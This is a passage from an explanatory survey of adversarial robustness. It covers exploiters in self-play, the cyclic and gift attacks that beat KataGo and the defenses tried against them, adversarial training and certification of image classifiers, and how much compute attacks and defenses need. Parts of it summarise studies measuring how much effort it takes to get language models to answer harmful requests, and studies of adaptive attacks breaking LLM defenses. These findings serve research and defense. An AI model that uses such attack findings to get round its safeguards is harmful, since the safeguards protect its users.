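Researchers who evolve populations against each other ran into the same problems well before deep learning. One is *cycling*, in which the populations return to strategies they had abandoned. Another is *forgetting*, in which a population loses the ability to beat old opponents because no current opponent tests that ability. Hillis's parasites, for instance, could in principle stop testing for a flaw once the sorting networks had fixed it, and the flaw could then return. A third is *disengagement*, in which one side gets so far ahead that every contest ends the same way, and the results no longer show which variants on either side are better.

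Matches between saved versions of the agents can show which kind of arms race is under way:

| Arms race | Newest agent against the previous one | Newest agent against much older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Progressing | Wins | Wins |
| Cycling | Wins | Loses to some |
| Stalled | No better than the last version did | No better than the last version did |

Forgetting, like cycling, shows up as losses to old opponents, though the agent may never return to its old strategy. Saving old opponents and continuing to train against them helps with both. It does little for disengagement, where the learner needs opponents closer to its own level.

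Results from these matches don't distinguish self-play that has stalled from self-play that has reached equilibrium, because agents stop improving in both cases. Progress in the matches doesn't imply robustness either, as the number-picking game shows. Checking for equilibrium or robustness requires a new exploiter from outside the population.

### What exploiters find

Ding ran that test on several methods, freezing each agent after training and then using reinforcement learning to train a new exploiter against it. The table gives the exploiter's score, so lower is better for the agent. A negative score means the exploiter lost on average. Scores are comparable only within a row. For the video games, they come from the best of five training runs.

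| Game | Simple self-play | Fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game, 3 states | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Random game, 6 states | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Slime Volleyball | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Boxing | 99.5 | 93.7 | 66.9 | −90.3 |
| Double Dunk | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| Pong | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| Tennis | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Surround | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

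In the two small random games, the population methods are clearly less exploitable than simple self-play. Results in the six video games are mixed. PSRO beats simple self-play in four, and fictitious self-play in three. In Boxing, the self-play agent sometimes learned to hide in a corner. That works against an opponent that never learned to look there, but the exploiter soon found the agent and won by a wide margin.

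Nash-DQN, the method the dissertation proposes, estimates the value of every pair of moves in the current situation and solves the resulting small zero-sum game, rather than building a population of whole strategies. It did best in every row except Slime Volleyball. However, a negative score can reflect a weak exploiter. When exploiters in five of the video games were given five times as many episodes, the Double Dunk agents turned out to be exploitable.

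Street Fighter II is a harder test. The measure here is the exploiter's win rate, and 50% would mean the exploiter found no weakness. Elo ratings come from matches between the methods' best agents and the game's built-in opponents. Each table cell gives results for the left-hand and right-hand player.

| Method | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning independently | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
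| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training raised the left-hand player's rating by 600 points over independent learning and lowered the exploiter's win rate against that player by two percentage points. For the right-hand player, the exploiter did slightly better against the league agent than against the independent one. The league also used about 14 times as many training steps. Within the league, the two sides appeared to be improving against each other, and at one stage the current main agent was beating every opponent on the other side except the opposing main agent. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

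I take this as fairly strong evidence against reading robustness off a rating.

A rating summarizes an agent's results against known opponents, and in this game it barely predicted how the agent would do against a new one.

How well the search finds best responses may matter as much as the choice of opponents. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PSRO loop but replaces reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes each best response as a Python program. The prompt contains the game's rules and either the code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium. In some versions, the model also revises its program after seeing how it scored.

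They tested this against 43 programs from old competitions, in matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a program can look for patterns in its opponent's moves. Ordinary PSRO lost by 109 points per match on average and by 423 against its toughest opponent. The version with an evolutionary search over programs won by 50 on average and lost by 25 against its toughest opponent. A simpler version that revised one program at a time won by 160 on average but lost by 38 at worst. These are large improvements after 20 iterations of the loop. However, the toughest of 43 opponents is a much weaker test than a trained exploiter, and the language model may have learned about these well-known programs from its training data.

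### Self-sabotage in cooperative games

The argument for self-play depends on one side's loss being the other's gain. When two agents share a reward, self-play leads them to avoid each other's weaknesses instead of exposing them, and they often end up unable to work with anyone else. Rewarding one of them for the other's failure doesn't fix this. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why with a small game much like this one, in which both players receive the number shown:

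| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversarial partner always plays E. The learner gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing, as in a maze with an unreachable goal. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, because the partner also gives up its own reward.

Their remedy is to allow only *rational* partners, whose strategy is a best response to something the learner might do. C is a best response to A, and D to B, but E is never a best response. Against a learner that plays A, the worst rational partner plays D, and the learner can improve by playing B more often. The process settles when the learner plays A and B half the time each, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, since hurting the opponent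 as much as possible is already a best response.

Checking this condition directly is difficult for neural networks. *Rational policy gradient* enforces it indirectly by giving each adversarial agent a separate training partner, a *manipulator*:

1. The agent trains only to earn as much reward as possible with its manipulator, so it always learns to cooperate with someone.
2. The algorithm lets the agent take a few such learning steps and then measures how it does with its real partner.
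3. It adjusts the manipulator so that the same learning steps would make the agent a more difficult partner.
4. After training, the developer discards the manipulators.

In the cooking game Overcooked, two agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 240 together, but an agent trained this way scored 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to rely on its partner moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary moved counterclockwise. Earlier methods for producing varied partners got low scores in the same kitchen by having agents stand in front of the plates.

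Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents in a game where two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same color without seeing each other. The self-play agent's reward fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 under an attack that searches for partners with whom another agent succeeds but this one fails. An agent trained with the rational version of PAIRED earned 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the same attack. But the method doesn't make every training objective robust. A version that rewards agents for developing different strategies earned 0.98 in training and 0.25 under attack.

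## Superhuman Go programs against newly trained adversaries

Researchers have repeatedly trained adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs while playing Go badly. These programs were trained by self-play, and Go is where self-play should be most likely to produce robust agents. The game is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. The programs are also far stronger than any human, and Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture suggests that cycles are rare among players this strong.

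In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues tried this kind of attack on simulated humanoid robots that had learned a two-player contest through self-play. They froze one robot's policy and trained an *adversarial policy* against it, meaning a strategy that makes a particular opponent do badly through ordinary play. But the robots played worse than people would, and an adversary could often win by provoking small changes in their movements, so the attack may have worked only because the robots were weak players.

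### Training against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then tries out those moves and the replies to them, using the network to judge the resulting positions. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches. KataGo plays itself with search, and its network learns to predict the moves and results of those games. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), its creator says he named it after *kata*, the martial-arts forms that people practice without an opponent.

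The attack replaces self-play with *victim-play*:

1. The researchers freeze a copy of KataGo. The attacker may run the copy's network on any position but can't see its weights.
2. The adversary, a separate network with random initial weights, plays against the frozen copy. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
3. When the adversary searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
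4. The first opponent is an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version or allow more search.

The first adversary exploited a scoring rule. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as territory if enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones. KataGo without search would pass too early, and the adversary would then pass and win on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated victim-play against this version, the new adversary found a much more serious weakness.

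### The ring

Stones of one color that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all of them.

In the *cyclic attack*, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur would manage, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary captures the entire ring and wins. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

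With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and later estimates lowered this to 10%.

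The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs who would lose badly to KataGo or a professional beat the adversary easily. This adversary doesn't fit the spinning-top picture, though the picture may still hold for the strategies people normally use.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without training against either, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should almost never win. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited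 this weakness before this work.

### Defense 1: practice positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. They later added positions found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even though the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the adversary by training it further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

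Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others on later networks. Fine-tuning the adversary raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defense. The new strategy was a slight variant of the old one.

They also found a *gift attack*, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly offers two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's *superko* rule forbids. As a result, the adversary saves a group of stones that KataGo had effectively captured. This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer says that the network's predictions in such positions don't change when the superko rule does.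 The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network has apparently not learned to account for it.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a new cyclic attack to the network's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic adversary, which got KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

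That last round of fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train the KataGo network. Including the training of the earlier adversaries it built on raises the figure to 9%. Neither percentage directly compares the compute needed for attack and defense, because most of KataGo's training was for playing well in general.

Humans can also carry out the newer attacks, though some are harder than others. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the same project, reports that Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits with the large-ring attack after two failed attempts, compared with more than 20 for an earlier cyclic attack. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo at a single visit.

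### Defense 2: nine rounds of attack and defense

The developers had added new positions only after someone found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by repeatedly training KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then fine-tuning the adversary to beat the new KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength.

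After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits. It retained its earlier defenses partly because its training data still included games from every round. The adversaries could also generally beat older versions of KataGo. Matches between saved versions would therefore have shown both sides progressing rather than cycling.

KataGo was still far from robust. The ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. This adversary had no access to the intermediate KataGo networks, but it found another form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the defended KataGo.

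The defense did make such attacks harder, since this adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary had similar results, winning 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The defended KataGo is still vulnerable at high visits, where the ninth adversary beats it. Training progress is also hard to extrapolate. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

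Making the network more robust also seems to have weakened its ordinary play somewhat. The original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

The nine defensive phases took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Blocking a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. But a developer who trains this way has to do both, and the compute needed to find attacks limited the experiment to nine rounds.

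### Defense 3: a different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, whose layers mostly combine information from neighboring points. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so such a network might fail to recognize it as a single group. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part.

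At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the top humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A fine-tuned adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

This shows that replacing the convolutional network doesn't remove the weakness. It is less informative about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training. The adversary, including its earlier versions, used more than four times that amount.

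The table compares the main attacks. The compute column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries each attack built on, and dashes mark combinations left out of the comparison.

| Target | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Adversary's compute as a share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
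| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer program | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

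The May 2024 network had more defensive training than the December 2023 network but lost more often at high visit counts. This doesn't mean the extra training backfired, because the large-ring adversary also beat the December network more often at 65,536 visits (35%) than the adversary trained against that network did (27%). Both networks had the weakness, and the earlier adversary exploited it less effectively.

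Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two kinds of layer. This lowered the original attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, they tested against a fixed attack, which KataGo's developers had already blocked without changing the type of network.

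### Too little variety, or too little generalization?

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. In self-play, KataGo always faces an opponent with its own strength and habits. If neither copy tries to build or attack rings, neither gets much practice with them, and misjudging them doesn't lose games. This resembles Pollack and Blair's mediocre stable states, in which two copies of a learner do not exploit each other's weaknesses.

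Self-play probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 Go networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players, and the attack beat the purely convolutional version an estimated 70% of the time. Rings are also rare in human games, so any training data drawn from ordinary play may contain too few of them.

A shortage of examples matters so much because the networks generalize poorly from the ones they get. People usually understand the attack after seeing it a few times, and someone who can stop one version can stop them all. Against KataGo, changing the shape of the stones inside the ring can be enough to make the attack work again. In his *Beyond the Board* comment, KataGo's developer lists some of the features that can vary: the size of the ring, whether it encloses safe space of its own, whether the group inside can survive,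 and how many liberties each group has. These combine into a huge number of cases. He expects any one adversary to settle on exploiting one or two flaws and leave many others undiscovered.

In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the developer suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, a shortcut he estimated would work in more than 99.9% of cases. On a ring, the information could travel all the way around, and the network might count the same liberties more than once. He was more than 70% confident that a shortcut of this kind, combined with scarce data, was the main cause of the failure. He also blamed convolution, but the transformer result weakens that part of his explanation.

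Defensive training seems to have changed how the network handles rings in general, at least a little, but not enough for it to recognize every dangerous one. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The clearest differences were in a few channels of a single layer, and defensive training had changed the activity in these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

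If generalization is the bottleneck, nine rounds may have been too few. Wang and colleagues found that attacking a defended KataGo took more compute for each point of win rate than attacking an undefended one. They think much more adversarial training could eventually make attacks take too much compute to be practical. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient ways to find varied attacks, so a defender can train against many more of them.

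They also suggest training against a population of opponents, which might discover the cyclic attack without outside help. They didn't test this. Ding's Street Fighter results are a reason for caution, because a new exploiter still beat league-trained agents more than 90% of the time. Another option is to let KataGo keep learning while someone attacks it. All the attacks here targeted a frozen network, which is easier to exploit.

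### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

By the time of the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu attributed the improvement to the extra training examples. But he called the underlying research problem "still unsolved" and expected KataGo to keep failing when a ring is large enough and the surrounding fights combine in an unfamiliar way.

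This assessment fits the earlier experiments, but it is the developer's judgment, not a new test. Accuracy on positions that KataGo once misjudged is also a poor guide to robustness, as the new attacks after nine rounds of defense showed. The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger type of network that KataGo began releasing that month.

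KataGo has since released transformer networks as well. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks give significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. That could make some ring positions easier for KataGo. However, the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a cyclic attack, so the new design alone is no reason to expect immunity. A fair test would be to train a new adversary against these networks at the visit counts people use.

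## Robustness measured against the attacker's search budget

An agent may be unbeaten only because its attackers stopped searching too early. One of the Go adversaries made little progress for a long time before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo when KataGo searched deeply, and a tester with less compute would have reported that KataGo was safe. A claim of robustness should therefore come with an *attacker budget*, which is the training compute, search steps or number of attempts an attacker can use to look for a failure.

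### A curve instead of a number

Let F(B) be the share of cases in which an agent fails under the best attack an attacker can find within search budget B. F never falls as B grows, because the attacker can always leave part of the budget unused. Robustness is then the whole curve, including where it starts, how fast it rises and whether it levels off. Testers can only plot results for the attacks they tried, so the true curve may be higher than the measured one.

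If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column shows a defense that halves the success rate.

| Attempts | One in 1,000 succeeds | One in 2,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

The defense only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. A tester who stops at 100 attempts would report that it prevents about half of all break-ins, but at 5,000 attempts it seems to do very little.

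Attempts are often not independent. If the agent always fails on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest, a single random attempt again succeeds 0.1% of the time, but repeating the attempt on the same input never helps, so the curve stays at 0.1%. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Uesato and colleagues' adversary, for instance, made a simulated humanoid fall after far fewer episodes than random testing needed.

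Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured such curves for attempts to make language models answer harmful requests. They argue that a success rate at a fixed number of queries doesn't show how much effort the attacker needed. A model that complies at once and a model that complies only on the tenth attempt both give a 100% success rate after ten queries. The researchers therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and report how many it takes to succeed on half the requests. The table shows this compute, in trillions of operations per request, for three attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and on a version with extra safety training.

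| Attack | Success in ten queries, original | Success in ten queries, safety-trained | Compute to 50%, original | Compute to 50%, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive per query | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189 |
| Intermediate | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Cheapest per query | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

An attacker can choose whichever method needs the smallest search budget, and by that standard the extra training raised the budget needed for a 50% success rate by about 16%. The intermediate attack alone would suggest a clear improvement, and the attack with the largest budget would suggest a serious setback. All these curves stop at ten queries, so they don't show what an attacker could do with more.

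### Training against an inner search

Adversarial training tries to lower the curve by putting attacks into the training data. Researchers worked out much of the method on image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image with changes too small to matter to a person that nonetheless makes the classifier give the wrong label. Madry and colleagues (2018) treated training against such images as a nested optimization problem, which Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, restate for a single image. Over a whole training set, it becomes

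min over θ of the average of [max over x′ near x of L(θ, x′, y)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. "Near" usually means that no color value in x′ differs from the corresponding value in x by more than a small limit ε. So ε limits which images the attacker can use, and the search budget limits how many of them it can try.

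The outer minimization is ordinary training. The inner maximization is an attack, usually *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

1. Start from a randomly altered copy of the image.
2. Calculate how each color value affects the loss, and move each one a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then train the network on the result.

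Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so a ten-step search makes training roughly eleven times as expensive.

The search rarely finds the true maximum. If the worst image near x has a loss of 5 and PGD finds one with a loss of 0.2, the network trains on the second image, which does little to correct the worse error. Training can reduce the loss it measures either by removing the network's errors near x or by moving them to places where this particular search doesn't find them.

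The second outcome is common when the inner search is very short. In *catastrophic overfitting*, a network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to longer searches while still resisting the short one it trained against. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the best fast training setup its researchers knew of collapsed in about half of its runs. A safeguard prevented this in all four runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the networks correctly classified 50.5% of test images under a strong attack. Only a method with a multi-step search did better, and it required several times as much computation.

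A longer search doesn't help with changes outside the search space. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The classifiers became robust to new arrangements of the shapes, but not to new colors. The six people tested on a ten-class version of the task still averaged over 93% correct with the heaviest overlay.

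### Weak tests and stronger ones

Many published defenses looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks. Marro and Lombardi list several examples. Papernot and colleagues proposed a defense called defensive distillation in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner also got past several programs meant to detect adversarial examples, and He and colleagues broke combinations of weak defenses. Two later papers, from 2020 and 2022, each broke a collection of newer defenses. Often a defense had made the loss useless for guiding gradient search without removing the errors. PGD then got stuck, and the inventors took its failure as evidence of robustness.

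Researchers responded by standardizing the tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advise testers to adapt their attacks to the defense, use several kinds of attack and check that each search has run long enough. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a defense's inventor can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, reports that AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications in almost every case.

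Researchers still use weaker attacks alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests classifiers with a one-step attack and with PGD at 20 and 100 steps, but describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

The leaderboard itself, RobustBench, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε set to 8/255, about 3% of the range of each color value.

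| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| A regularization defense published in 2020 | 93.8% | 0.3% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 model first in June 2026. Although its training used 300 million synthetic images, an attacker can still make the model fail on more than a quarter of the test set. Some of those failures may be unavoidable. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, Bartoldson's team found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

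Robustness also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 98 defended models on this leaderboard with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The defended models averaged 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones on unaltered images.

Defenses can overfit to a standard test, so the leaderboard's maintainers invite attacks adapted to each defense. One entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an adapted attack, which put it in second place. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers added images that had fooled a related model. A third fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when testers restarted one of the searches 30 times, using more computation but the same method.

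Language-model developers have repeated much of this history. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses. The defenses' inventors had reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Why defending may be harder than attacking

Marro and Lombardi argue that defenses keep failing because attackers and defenders face different mathematical problems. Their results concern *ReLU networks*, which use only addition, multiplication by constants and the function max(x, 0). Such networks can do logic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, then

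- "not x" is 1 − x,
- "x and y" is max(x + y − 1, 0),
- "x or y" is 1 − max(1 − x − y, 0).

A ReLU network can evaluate any SAT formula, so finding an input that changes its output can be as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. Checking a proposed input only requires running the network once. Deciding whether a successful attack exists within a given region is therefore NP-complete.

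The defender has to find weights for which *every* input in the region gets the same label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class with one exhaustive search nested inside another, even if the network only has to be robust around a single input. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any SAT formula instantly. If so, robust training is strictly harder than attacking in the worst case. (This reverses the balance in Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem, where the sampler has to outrun the solver it defeats.)

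Assuming the standard conjectures, the theorem rules out a fast method that always finds robust weights when they exist, but it does not establish how often the hard cases occur in practice. The proofs use networks built to encode formulas, and they depend on which weights the designer allows. If any weights were allowed, a network that gave every input the same label would be perfectly robust and easy to find.

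Attacking a neural network is NP-complete, but this worst-case hardness can matter little in practice, since short gradient searches routinely fool ordinary networks. Marro and Lombardi compared fast attacks with an exact solver on small image classifiers with 2,000 to 80,000 weights. A pool of seven fast attacks found adversarial examples whose average distance from the original was 2% to 5% greater than the minimum computed by the solver. This comparison excludes the 12% to 16% of cases that the solver could not settle. At their quicker settings, the fast attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment with the exact solver took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

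Defenders can use approximations too, so the theorem doesn't prove that they must lose. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that the gap matters in practice, because nested logical problems are much harder for solvers than plain SAT. They also mention that, complexity classes aside, an attacker can concentrate on one input and probe the finished model, while a defender has to protect many inputs before seeing any attack.

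### Certified robustness

A defender who can prove that no successful attack exists within a given region doesn't need to guess the attacker's search budget. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when 2a − 3b + 1 is positive, and an attacker can change a and b by at most 0.1 each. The score can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. An input with a score of 0.8 therefore stays positive even if the attacker has unlimited compute, but a score of 0.3 can be pushed below zero.

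Exact calculation is usually too slow for a deep network, so a certifier computes an outer limit on how far the scores can move. If the label stays the same even at that limit, the input is certified. If not, the input may still be safe, because the limit may be too loose. Another method, *randomized smoothing*, averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how much a small change can affect the result.

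RobustBench includes one certified model, from 2020. It classifies 32.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees 32.24% against any attack within the permitted region. However much computation an attacker uses within that region, the model's failure rate can therefore exceed the measured one by at most 0.4 percentage points. The leading model has no such limit, so its 73.7% accuracy under attack could fall if someone finds a better attack.

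Certification lowers accuracy, however. The certified 2020 model gets only 44.7% of unaltered images right, fewer than the leading model gets right under the best known attack. Newer certified models may do better, but any certificate holds only within its region. A certificate for color changes of 3% doesn't cover rotating the photograph or laying a pattern over it.

### How much compute a defense needs

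Without certificates, the practical question is how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using language models turned into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model on 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

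They then measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. This gap grows with each doubling. If each doubling by the defender multiplied the attacker's required compute by 1.5, ten doublings would multiply the defender's compute by 1,024 and the attacker's by only about 58.

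The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could require more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with up to 12 billion parameters and assumes that attackers don't find more efficient methods.

Canale (2026) reanalyzed these data in a preregistered study, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, to find how much defense compute it takes to reduce attack success to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Training used searches of 8 to 64 steps and testing used 128, at least twice as many as any model had faced in training.

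All 16 spam classifiers, which ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, reached the target. The defense compute they needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much defense compute. Its original training took about ten times as much compute, so defense compute fell from about 0.3% of training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though one was too uncertain to classify.

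By contrast, no saved version of any model trained against a much weaker attack met the target against the stronger attack on any of the four tasks. Even against the best versions, the stronger attack succeeded 15% to 35% of the time. The weaker search missed failures that the stronger attack found, and no amount of it in these experiments made up for that.

The figure of 0.60 is less certain than its interval suggests. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the search lengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the small models' compute and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models did share a schedule, but they provided too little data to settle whether it was. The attacker's budget was also fixed at 128 steps, so the exponent describes how the compute needed to defend against an attack of that length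 grows with model size. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that, at any given model size, an attacker succeeds more often as its budget grows.

Scale without adversarial training is a weaker defense. Howe and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more robust. Across 36 image models, Zimmerli and colleagues found that average attack success was only about 3 percentage points lower with ten times more training data, and about 13 points lower with ten times more parameters. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects partly overlap.

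### Spending compute after the input arrives

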